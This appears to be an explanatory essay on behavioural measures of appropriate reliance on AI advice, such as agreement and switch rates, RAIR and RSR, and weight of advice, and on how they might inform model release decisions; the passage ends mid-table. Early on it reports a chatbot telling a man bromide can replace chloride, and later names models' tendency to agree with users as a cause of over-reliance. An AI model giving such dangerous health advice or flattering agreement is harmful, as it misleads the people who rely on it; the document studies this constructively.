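# Which behavioral measures of appropriate reliance should inform AI model release decisions

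## What is appropriate reliance, and why might a release decision depend on it?

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Over-reliance is following advice one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice one should have followed. Researchers first studied both problems in people using autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Chatbots have since brought them into everyday life, and health questions are a clear example.

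In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth describes a 60-year-old man who decided to stop consuming chloride after reading that table salt was bad for him. He consulted ChatGPT and read there that bromide can replace chloride. He then ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. When he arrived at an emergency department, he was convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

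Marly Garnreiter, who lives in Paris, made the opposite mistake and relied on ChatGPT too little. NDTV reported that in early 2024 she had night sweats and itchy skin, which she attributed to grief after her father's death. Her medical tests had shown nothing alarming. ChatGPT told her that blood cancer was possible, but her friends told her to rely on real doctors, and she let the matter drop. Months later, scans showed a large mass on her left lung, and doctors diagnosed Hodgkin lymphoma.

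With hindsight both were failures, but Garnreiter was weighing clean test results against a chatbot's guess, and it was not foolish to set the guess aside. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two ways of grading such a choice, both taken from Fok and Weld. Under outcome grading, people rely appropriately when they accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, while under strategy grading they do so when they follow the AI where it could be expected to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly by deferring to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong, but outcome grading counts that occasion as a failure. Most experiments still grade by outcome, so their results are more informative as rates over many cases than as judgments of any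 one person.

How much a person can gain by deciding case by case whether to follow an AI depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if the errors have no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. Deciding case by case helps only if some errors are systematic enough to notice. They also propose a stricter definition, under which reliance is appropriate only when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. If a person is right 60% of the time alone, the AI 95%, and the two together 90%, their reliance fails this standard even though the AI raised the person's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

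### Initial answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on reliance use a design from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The judge, who makes the decision, first answers alone, then sees the advisor's advice, and then gives a final answer.

Schemmer and colleagues ran a typical version with 200 people recruited online. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews, decided whether each was genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. For half the participants, the words that had influenced the verdict were highlighted. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, to have enough errors to study.

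The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, compares the labels researchers give these combinations. Of the two labelling schemes that matter most here, the older one uses only the advice and the final answer, while the one from Schemmer and colleagues also uses the initial answer.

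| Initial answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label without the initial answer | Label with the initial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct reliance on the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
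| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

Unless researchers record a person's initial answer, they can't tell whether the AI persuaded that person to abandon a correct view or the person would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues regard the difference between these cases as ethical as well as statistical. They exclude the four combinations in which the advice only confirms the person's initial answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

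This scheme discards a lot of data. If a person and an AI are each right 90% of the time, independently, on questions with two possible answers, they agree on 82 questions in 100, which leaves only 18 usable. The scheme also works best for two-answer questions. In a diagnosis, the doctor's first idea and the AI's suggestion can be different and both wrong, and a doctor who switches to the AI's suggestion has still relied on the AI.

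Garnreiter's case fits the table because the initial answer (grief) was wrong, the advice was right, and the final answer was wrong. The case of the man with the bromide is harder to place because nobody recorded what he would have eaten if he hadn't asked.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect, which they attributed largely to false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes examples of both. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how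 people will then perform, and observed that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Some of the responsibility for these failures therefore lies with whoever decides to deploy the system.

Disuse can be a bigger problem than misuse. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six simulated diagnosis studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's second opinion and then decided. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time, and disuse was more common than misuse. The paper reports appropriate reliance in only 28% of cases, but its formula gives no credit when doctor and AI agree on the right diagnosis unless the doctor's confidence also rose, so many satisfactory cases count against the doctors.

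Not every study asks for an initial answer. In a concurrent protocol the advice is on the screen from the start and the person answers once. In a sequential protocol the person answers first and sees the advice afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found the sequential kind in 20 of their 22 studies and the concurrent kind in four, some studies having used both. The choice limits what researchers can calculate:

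- The agreement rate (how often final answers match the advice), the accuracy of final answers, and over- and under-reliance in the older sense all work under either protocol.
- The switch rate (how often people who disagreed with the advice came round to it) needs an initial answer. So does weight of advice, which measures how far a numerical estimate moved.
- Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues built from the four combinations they keep, need an initial answer and a known correct one.

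The measures that best isolate the influence of advice require people to write down their own view before they see the advice. Few chatbot users normally do this, and having to do so may change how they treat the reply.

### Why asking people about trust is not enough

Trust differs from reliance, so asking users how much they trust a model is no substitute for observing what they do, though it would be far easier. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and it also depends on other considerations, such as whether there is time to use the system and whether using it is worth the effort. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's recommendation anyway because it is the best option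 available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

In the experiment with hotel reviews, reliance differed between the two groups while reported trust was nearly the same. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time if they saw highlighted words and 29.6% of the time if they saw only the verdict. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.4 in one group and 4.45 in the other. The difference in behaviour only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence, but a trust survey would not have detected it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was moderate, at 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

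Even a survey that perfectly predicted whether people follow a system's advice would not show whether they follow it when it is right. As Raees and Papangelis note, a person may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Ratings cannot replace observing behaviour, but they can help explain it, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected some.

### From user behaviour to a release decision

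When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran on the model and the safeguards it put in place. The developer first has to make a release decision. It can release the model, delay it, restrict it to certain users or uses, or release it with changes to the model or the product around it.

A developer might reasonably think that accuracy tests are enough for this purpose, since a model that is seldom wrong will seldom mislead anyone. The trouble is that harm depends on how many errors people act on. Suppose that models A and B each give ten wrong answers in a hundred. Users of model A notice seven of the ten and act on three. Model B's errors read exactly like its correct answers, so its users notice two and act on eight. A model C with only five errors, none of which anyone notices, still leads its users astray more often than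 model A does. (A full comparison would also count the correct answers that wary users of model A throw away.)

Some evidence suggests that real errors can be convincing in this way. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations from an AI tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) expect the problem to grow, because more capable systems produce more convincing outputs and their remaining mistakes are harder to detect. Confirming this prediction would require measurements on successive models.

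A model can be much more accurate on its own than people are when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the group without them.

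In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, depending on the model, but users often didn't include it in their final answers. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

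These models are old, and a current one might well ask about the missing symptoms and state its main suggestion more clearly. But the standard tests did not reveal the problem. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded, and results with simulated patients only weakly predicted results with real users. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public deployment in healthcare, and Cabitza and colleagues also want reliance measured before diagnostic systems go into use.

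The result of such a test depends on the user and the surrounding system as well as the model. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of over-reliance into features of the model (such as a confident tone or a tendency to agree with the user), the system around it (such as warnings and extra confirmation steps), and the user (such as expertise and time to check). Changing the presentation alone can change the result. In an experiment that Passi and colleagues describe, people agreed with wrong AI outputs 61% of the time, and 47% when the screen also showed background facts they could check the outputs against.

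Other changes make a product look better without helping people spot mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from participants following correct advice more often. They corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

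A reliance result therefore applies to a model in a particular setting. The same model may reach nurses through a hospital's software, programmers through a coding tool and everyone else through a chat window, and a developer can infer little about the others from a good result in one. The setting also affects how a developer should respond to a bad result. If people accept too many errors because the interface gives them no way to check the model's output, changing the interface may be enough, and delaying the model's release would help them only if someone used the time to make that change.

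## What do agreement and switch rates show, and does splitting them by correctness help?

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up with the same answer as the AI. Researchers long treated a higher count as better, partly because they often assumed that the advice was perfect, as Schemmer and colleagues point out. If the advice is sometimes wrong, the count can rise because people accept more correct answers, more wrong answers or both. Researchers have therefore tried splitting the count by whether the advice was correct.

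### Counting matches and changes of mind

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for most of the commonly used measures of reliance. It uses them in an experiment in which 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

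Suppose people make 1,000 yes/no decisions. Their initial answer is right in 700, the AI is right in 800, and the two make their mistakes independently. Two new hypothetical models, A and B, are equally accurate but present their answers differently, so B's users are much more willing to change their minds. Nobody changes their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Initial answer | AI advice | Decisions | Switches with model A | Switches with model B |
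|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 560 | none | none |
| wrong | right | 240 | 120 | 192 |
| right | wrong | 140 | 28 | 84 |
| wrong | wrong | 60 | none | none |

In 620 of the 1,000 decisions, the person and the AI give the same answer before any advice appears. Model A's users add 148 matches by switching, for an agreement rate of 76.8%. Model B's users add 276, for a rate of 89.6%. Most of each rate comes from the initial agreement, which would be 62% even if nobody read the advice, and higher with more skilled users or a more accurate model. The ideal rate here is 86% rather than 100%, because that is how often people would match the AI if they accepted every useful correction and rejected every wrong one.

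The switch rate excludes the 620 decisions where the user and the model already agreed. Among the remaining 380, it is 38.9% for model A and 72.6% for model B. It measures the advice's influence better than the agreement rate does, but it doesn't show whether that influence helps. Perfect users would switch in 63.2% of disagreements and finish with 94% of their answers right. Users who switched at random at the same rate would finish with about 76% right.

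An experiment on lie detection shows that the switch rate can fail badly as a warning. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 Americans each read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. For each transcript, participants guessed who was genuine, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected transcripts to create AI advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five.

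Advisers with similar switch rates can have very different effects on accuracy. When participants weren't told how accurate the adviser was, they switched to its answer in about 22% of decisions with the worst adviser, 24% with the middle one and 25% with the best. These rates are statistically equivalent. But the share of right answers fell by about 5 percentage points with the worst adviser, fell by about 2 with the middle one (which could be chance) and rose by about 10 with the best.

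This seems to be because participants expected the AI to get about three in five right, whichever adviser they had. When the researchers disclosed the true accuracy, the switch rates spread to 14%, 17% and 23%, and the loss with the worst adviser almost disappeared.

Two features of the study limit the comparison. Bhattacharya and colleagues divide by all decisions, including those in which the participant and the AI already agreed, so their figures are lower than switch rates calculated in the usual way. Each adviser also had its own five transcripts, and the worst adviser's transcripts were harder for people too. Participants got only 28% of these right on their own, below the 33% expected from guessing among three contestants. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the transcripts.

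In a smaller follow-up, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked new participants to estimate the AI's accuracy before they decided whether to switch. This alone changed how often people switched to the worst adviser. Adding a survey question to such a test can therefore alter the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

### Splitting by whether the advice was right

One fix is to calculate the agreement rate separately for correct and incorrect advice. Model A's users agree with 85% of the correct advice and 44% of the incorrect advice, while model B's users agree with 94% and 72%. The split reveals a trade-off that a single rate can't show, since model B's users accept more of the correct advice but also more of the incorrect advice. However, the 44% overstates model A's influence. Of the 88 final answers that match its wrong advice, 60 were the same wrong answer the user had given before seeing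 the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues remove the coincidences from both halves. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of available corrections that people accept, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers they keep when the AI wrongly contradicts them. Schemmer and colleagues treat the pair as a two-dimensional measure, the appropriateness of reliance, and set no pass mark. Whoever uses the measure can choose levels that meet legal, ethical or performance requirements.

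He and colleagues also use accuracy after initial disagreement, the share of final answers that are correct among decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. With two possible answers, this is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often each kind of disagreement occurs. With four possible answers, as in their logic questions, it also includes cases where the person and the AI were wrong in different ways, which RAIR and RSR leave out.

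| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 76.8% | 89.6% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 38.9% | 72.6% |
| Agreement with correct advice | final answers that match correct advice ÷ decisions with correct advice | 85% | 94% |
| Agreement with incorrect advice | final answers that match incorrect advice ÷ decisions with incorrect advice | 44% | 72% |
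| RAIR | switches to correct advice ÷ decisions where only the AI was right | 50% | 80% |
| RSR | right answers kept ÷ decisions where only the person was right | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all decisions | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Which model looks better depends on the measure. Model B does better on RAIR and both accuracy measures, while model A does better on RSR and agreement with incorrect advice. Model B also passes the strict test that Schemmer and colleagues propose, in which the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone. Its users reach 80.8% accuracy, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 70% for people alone. Model A's users narrowly miss, at 79.2%. Model B passes even though its users abandon 60% of their correct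 answers when the AI's advice is incorrect.

Adding the two failure rates together doesn't settle which model is better either. *Adjust for Trust* reports total inappropriate reliance as the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, both calculated on disagreements. In the example, model A scores 20 plus 50, or 70, and model B scores 60 plus 20, or 80. Model A has the lower total, although its users get fewer answers right. The sum gives the two rates equal weight, but the example has 240 chances to accept a correction and only 140 chances to be misled.

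### What the split has revealed in experiments

In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR, the rate at which participants with a wrong initial answer switched to correct AI advice, by about nine percentage points. A plain switch rate would have combined these switches with switches to wrong advice, and the AI was wrong on half the reviews. The split also shows that, even with the highlighting, participants whose initial answer was wrong kept it about six times in ten when the AI was right.

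Schemmer and colleagues wanted a common measure because earlier results were difficult to compare. They list five experiments in which people saw which features had most influenced an AI's verdict. These explanations improved appropriate reliance in two experiments, worsened it in two and made no difference in one. But some researchers had recorded people's accuracy after correct and incorrect advice, and others had recorded how often people followed the advice, so it is hard to tell how much the results differed because of the explanations rather than the measures.

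Splitting switch rates by correctness can also show two failures moving in opposite directions. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, and reported after each case how much they trusted the AI. When their trust was higher, they switched more often on the next case. They accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A single switch rate could have looked moderate while both kinds of error were common. The study had only 20 doctors in each condition, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the differences.

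Cabitza and colleagues found a more lopsided pattern in their six simulated diagnosis studies. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct diagnosis, doctors seldom gave it up. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong one, their odds of keeping the mistake were roughly twice their odds of fixing it. The switch rate ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point in the knee study and about 9 in the spine study. The spine study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so this is weak evidence that more switching is better, at least for stubborn experts.

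Splitting results by correctness can lead readers to mistake an effect detected in only one group for a difference between the groups. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations seemed to help only with correct advice, but a direct test found no measurable difference between their effects on correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.387). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Explanations may simply have made people slightly more willing to follow any advice, with too little data to detect the harm when the advice was wrong. In the same experiment, showing the advice in separate parts instead of as one combined verdict did measurably reduce how often people corrected wrong advice.

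### Which mistake is worse?

RAIR and RSR show that model B both helps and misleads more people than model A, so a developer choosing between them has to compare the two effects. An induced error occurs when someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and a missed correction occurs when someone keeps a wrong answer despite right advice. Model B's users make 56 more induced errors than model A's (84 against 28) but miss 72 fewer corrections (48 against 120). Model A is therefore better only if an induced error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed correction (72 divided by 56). Final accuracy treats the two as equally bad, so it favours model B.

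To compare the two errors, imagine two people with chest pain from a heart attack. One plans to call an ambulance, but a chatbot talks them out of it. The other plans to wait and ignores the chatbot's advice to call. Both stay at home, so their medical situations are the same, but the ethical difference that Schemmer and colleagues see between such cases remains. A developer is also more responsible for a mistake that its product introduced than for one that its product failed to prevent. Neither argument gives an exact ratio, but 1.3 is a low threshold.

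The weighting matters even more when the alternative is not to release a model at all. Without an AI, people in the example get 300 decisions wrong. Model A's users fix 120 of those mistakes and add 28 new ones, or about 4.3 fixes per new mistake. Model B's users fix 192 and add 84, or about 2.3 fixes per new mistake. If a new mistake is as bad as three uncorrected ones, model A does more good than harm, while model B does more harm than good despite its higher final accuracy.

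These sums can show which model to prefer, but not why the users behave differently. Model B's users might be worse at recognising bad advice, or they might just be readier to accept advice of any kind. Another sort of measure, such as d-prime, is needed to separate these explanations. D-prime estimates how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The distinction affects the remedy, because a less insistent tone from the model could help people who are too willing to agree but would do little for people who can't spot an error.

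### One name, several formulas

Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views. Ten of the experiments follow the traditional view, which labels reliance without considering the initial answer. Another ten follow the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced only in 2023.

The dominance view, which two experiments use, comes from research on how technology can come to dominate its users' judgement. It classifies all eight combinations of initial answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental, including those in which the AI only confirms what the person already thought. If an AI makes the same wrong diagnosis as a doctor, for example, the doctor may stop looking for alternatives, and neither RAIR nor RSR would register any harm. The labels can be confusing, however,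 because switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", which would be a contradiction in terms in most other papers.

Even papers that use the word in its ordinary sense calculate it differently. Under the traditional view, the over-reliance rate is simply the rate of agreement with incorrect advice. *Adjust for Trust* counts only disagreements in which the AI was wrong, so that with two possible answers over-reliance is 100% minus RSR, and under-reliance is 100% minus RAIR. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis give in their appendix divide by all initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the example, the three methods give these results:

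| What the rate is a share of | Over-reliance, A | Over-reliance, B | Under-reliance, A | Under-reliance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incorrect advice (over-reliance) or all correct advice (under-reliance) | 44% | 72% | 15% | 6% |
| Disagreements where only the person was right (over-reliance) or only the AI was right (under-reliance) | 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| All initial disagreements | 7.4% | 22.1% | 31.6% | 12.6% |

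All three methods rank the models in the same order, but a developer could truthfully report model A's over-reliance rate as 44%, 20% or 7.4%. If one company reports 20% and another reports 10%, readers can't compare the two rates without knowing what each company divided by.

The summary measure of appropriate reliance that Cabitza and colleagues recommend has a related problem, because a fixed pass mark on it would partly test how often people and the AI disagree. The paper grades scores of 60% or more as excellent and scores below 30% as poor. A shared right answer earns no credit unless confidence rises, so users in the example who handled all 380 disagreements perfectly, but whose confidence never changed, would score 38%, which is only "fair".

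Raees and Papangelis also counted which measures the 22 experiments reported. Final accuracy was the most common, in 16. Over-reliance appeared in 13, RAIR in ten and RSR in nine. Under-reliance, the agreement rate and the switch rate appeared in eight each (though their appendix table lists only seven for the switch rate), and accuracy after initial disagreement in five. The field is probably less careful than these counts suggest, because the review left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

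The gap between 13 and eight matters for release decisions. Someone who measured only over-reliance would prefer model A by any of the three methods and not learn that its users miss 72 more corrections. Raees and Papangelis also say that researchers have somewhat overlooked under-reliance.

### How the mix of right and wrong advice changes the result

RAIR and RSR each use a small part of the data. In the example, RSR is based on only the 140 decisions in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. Even if every decision came from a different person, model A's RSR of 80% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. People's responses to a model's mistakes become harder to measure as the model improves, because there are fewer mistakes to study. If the AI were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, only 35 decisions in 1,000 would count, and the margin would grow to about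 13 points.

The numbers are even smaller for individuals. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI gave misleading advice on two questions in each batch of six. A participant's RSR for one batch can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it is undefined if they initially got both of those questions wrong. One solution is to pool decisions across participants, as *Adjust for Trust* does, but this gives more weight to people who disagree with the AI more often.

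Pooling participants can also hide opposite effects. He et al. gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their own mistakes. Those who had overrated themselves tended to rely on the AI more appropriately afterwards, although the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse, perhaps because the tutorial made them too confident that they could outperform the AI.

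Researchers often give participants worse advice than the AI would normally produce so that they can collect enough errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews. RAIR and RSR results from such studies can still apply at the AI's normal error rate, because RAIR uses only cases with correct advice and RSR uses only cases with incorrect advice. The agreement rate, the switch rate and final accuracy can't, because they depend on how much of the advice is wrong.

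The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision. For questions with two possible answers, if *h* is the share of decisions in which the person is right at first, *a* is the share in which the AI is right, and their mistakes are independent, then

final accuracy = *h* × *a* + RAIR × (1 − *h*) × *a* + RSR × *h* × (1 − *a*)

The formula's three terms cover decisions where both the person and the AI are right, where only the AI is right, and where only the person is right. With *h* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.8, the formula gives the earlier figures of 79.2% for model A and 80.8% for model B. If a researcher instead tests both models on questions where the AI is wrong half the time, and RAIR and RSR stay the same, model A's users finish with 70.5% right and model B's with 61%. Model B gives better final accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 76% of the time.

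A developer who knows RAIR and RSR can therefore estimate final accuracy for whatever error rate it expects in ordinary use, which it could not do from the final accuracy on a single test alone. The estimate assumes that people and the AI make their mistakes independently, which was not true for the lie-detection transcripts, where people did worst on the set that the AI mostly got wrong. It also assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way however many errors they have already seen. That is plausible when nobody tells them which answers were wrong, but people who do find out may become warier. A test full of errors would then make users look more careful than they are with a model that seldom fails.

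## What does weight of advice add when the answer is a number?

The switch rate, RAIR and RSR all measure whether people changed their answers, which suits questions with a few fixed options. When the answer is a number, people often move only part of the way toward the advice. Suppose someone expects a repair to cost $100, a chatbot estimates $140, and the person budgets $120. The switch rate would record no switch because the final answer doesn't match the advice, even though the chatbot influenced it.

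Weight of advice measures how far the person moved, as a fraction of the distance between the initial answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

For the repair, the weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they copied it. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they moved past it.

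Measuring only how close the final answer is to the advice would have the same flaw as the agreement rate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that the person's initial answer may already have been close to the advice.

### From human advisers to algorithms

Psychologists developed weight of advice to study advice between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997 and Yaniv in 2004. The paper gives a typical average of about 0.3, which means people usually stay much closer to their own view than to the adviser's.

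People also take advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer found in *Taking advice* that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, seemingly to share the responsibility.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used weight of advice to test the common belief that people distrust algorithms. Its first three experiments used the judge-advisor design with numerical advice. Everyone doing the same task saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' estimates.

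| Task | Participants | Weight with "algorithm" label | Weight with "people" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom someone would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction task, and on average they expected participants to give less weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's. In a later experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants.

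These experiments show the effect of a label, and they predate chatbots. Participants saw only a number, without the fluent explanation a language model would now give.

### How much weight is right?

A weight of 0.45 can be too high or too low. In the photograph task it was too low, because the advice was 163 pounds and the person in the photograph weighed 164. The right weight for advice depends on how large the user's and the AI's errors are, and on whether those errors tend to be in the same direction.

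If a person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the final error is (1 − *w*) times the person's own error plus *w* times the AI's error. Provided that neither is systematically too high or too low, the average squared error is smallest when

*w* = (human variance − covariance) ÷ (human variance + AI variance − 2 × covariance)

Variance here is the average squared error of each party alone. Covariance is positive when they tend to miss in the same direction.

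Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and an AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the variances are 400 and 100. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The person's estimate should still get some weight because its errors partly cancel the AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 100 and the best weight on the AI's estimate is 300 ÷ 300, or 1, so the person's estimate adds nothing useful. The errors could be correlated in this way if both relied on the same outdated price list.

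The table gives the average squared error of the final answer for these two cases and for a much less accurate AI.

| Weight of advice | AI's standard deviation 10, independent errors | AI's standard deviation 10, correlation 0.5 | AI's standard deviation 40, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 260 | 292 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 175 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 112 | 1,040 |
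| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,600 |

Moving halfway towards the AI's answer is under-reliance on the accurate AI but over-reliance on the inaccurate one, where it leaves people worse off than if they had no advice. A developer therefore can't set one target weight for every model. If a new model cuts the AI's standard deviation from 10 to 5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 0.94, so users who still move halfway are under-relying more than before.

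Logg and colleagues compared actual weights with best weights in a further experiment with 671 people. Some participants read that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, which makes the best weight 0.5. Others read that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, which makes the best weight almost 1. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the single person (0.34 compared with 0.24), but their weight for the algorithm was further below the best weight.

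In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 89 people each judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display about a hundred times, and saw the right answer after each attempt. The computer's recommendations were accurate at first, then much worse, then accurate again. Participants gave them average weights of 0.57, 0.32 and 0.46 in these three stages. If participants' own errors roughly followed a bell curve, the best weights under the formula were about 0.95, 0.3 and 0.95. Participants therefore came closest to appropriate reliance in the second stage, when they gave the advice the least weight.

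Most people don't learn so quickly how accurate their adviser is, so they have to go by its reputation. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 independent samples, found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. An inaccurate description is therefore likely to lead people to give advice the wrong weight.

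### Problems with the ratio

Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, because the formula then divides by zero. This happened in 0.67% of the observations in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, which treats them as missing. Advice that is very close to the initial answer is a bigger problem, because small revisions then produce extreme weights. If the initial answer is 100 and the advice is 101, a final answer of 103 gives a weight of 3, and a final answer of 98 gives a weight of −2. In either case, the person may just have reconsidered their initial answer without relying on the advice.

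Researchers usually truncate such values, changing anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* truncated 2.67% of its observations, but in the colour experiment 26% fell outside the range. Love and colleagues attribute this largely to the imprecision of answering with a mouse on a sliding scale. Truncation created peaks at 0 and 1 that were not in the raw data, making it look as if many people had ignored the advice or copied it exactly.

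The best weight on advice can exceed 1. In the earlier example, it would be 1.33 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, although few people would know enough to overshoot the advice on purpose. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* therefore isn't quite right to defend truncation at 1 on the ground that nobody has reason to give advice more than full weight. The paper also ignores the direction of movement, so someone who goes from 100 to 80 after advice of 140 gets a weight of 0.5 instead of −0.5.

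The method of averaging can matter more than any of this. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 participants forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers set the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They then summarised the same forecasts in two ways:

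| Source of advice | Average of participants' weights | Single weight fitted to all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

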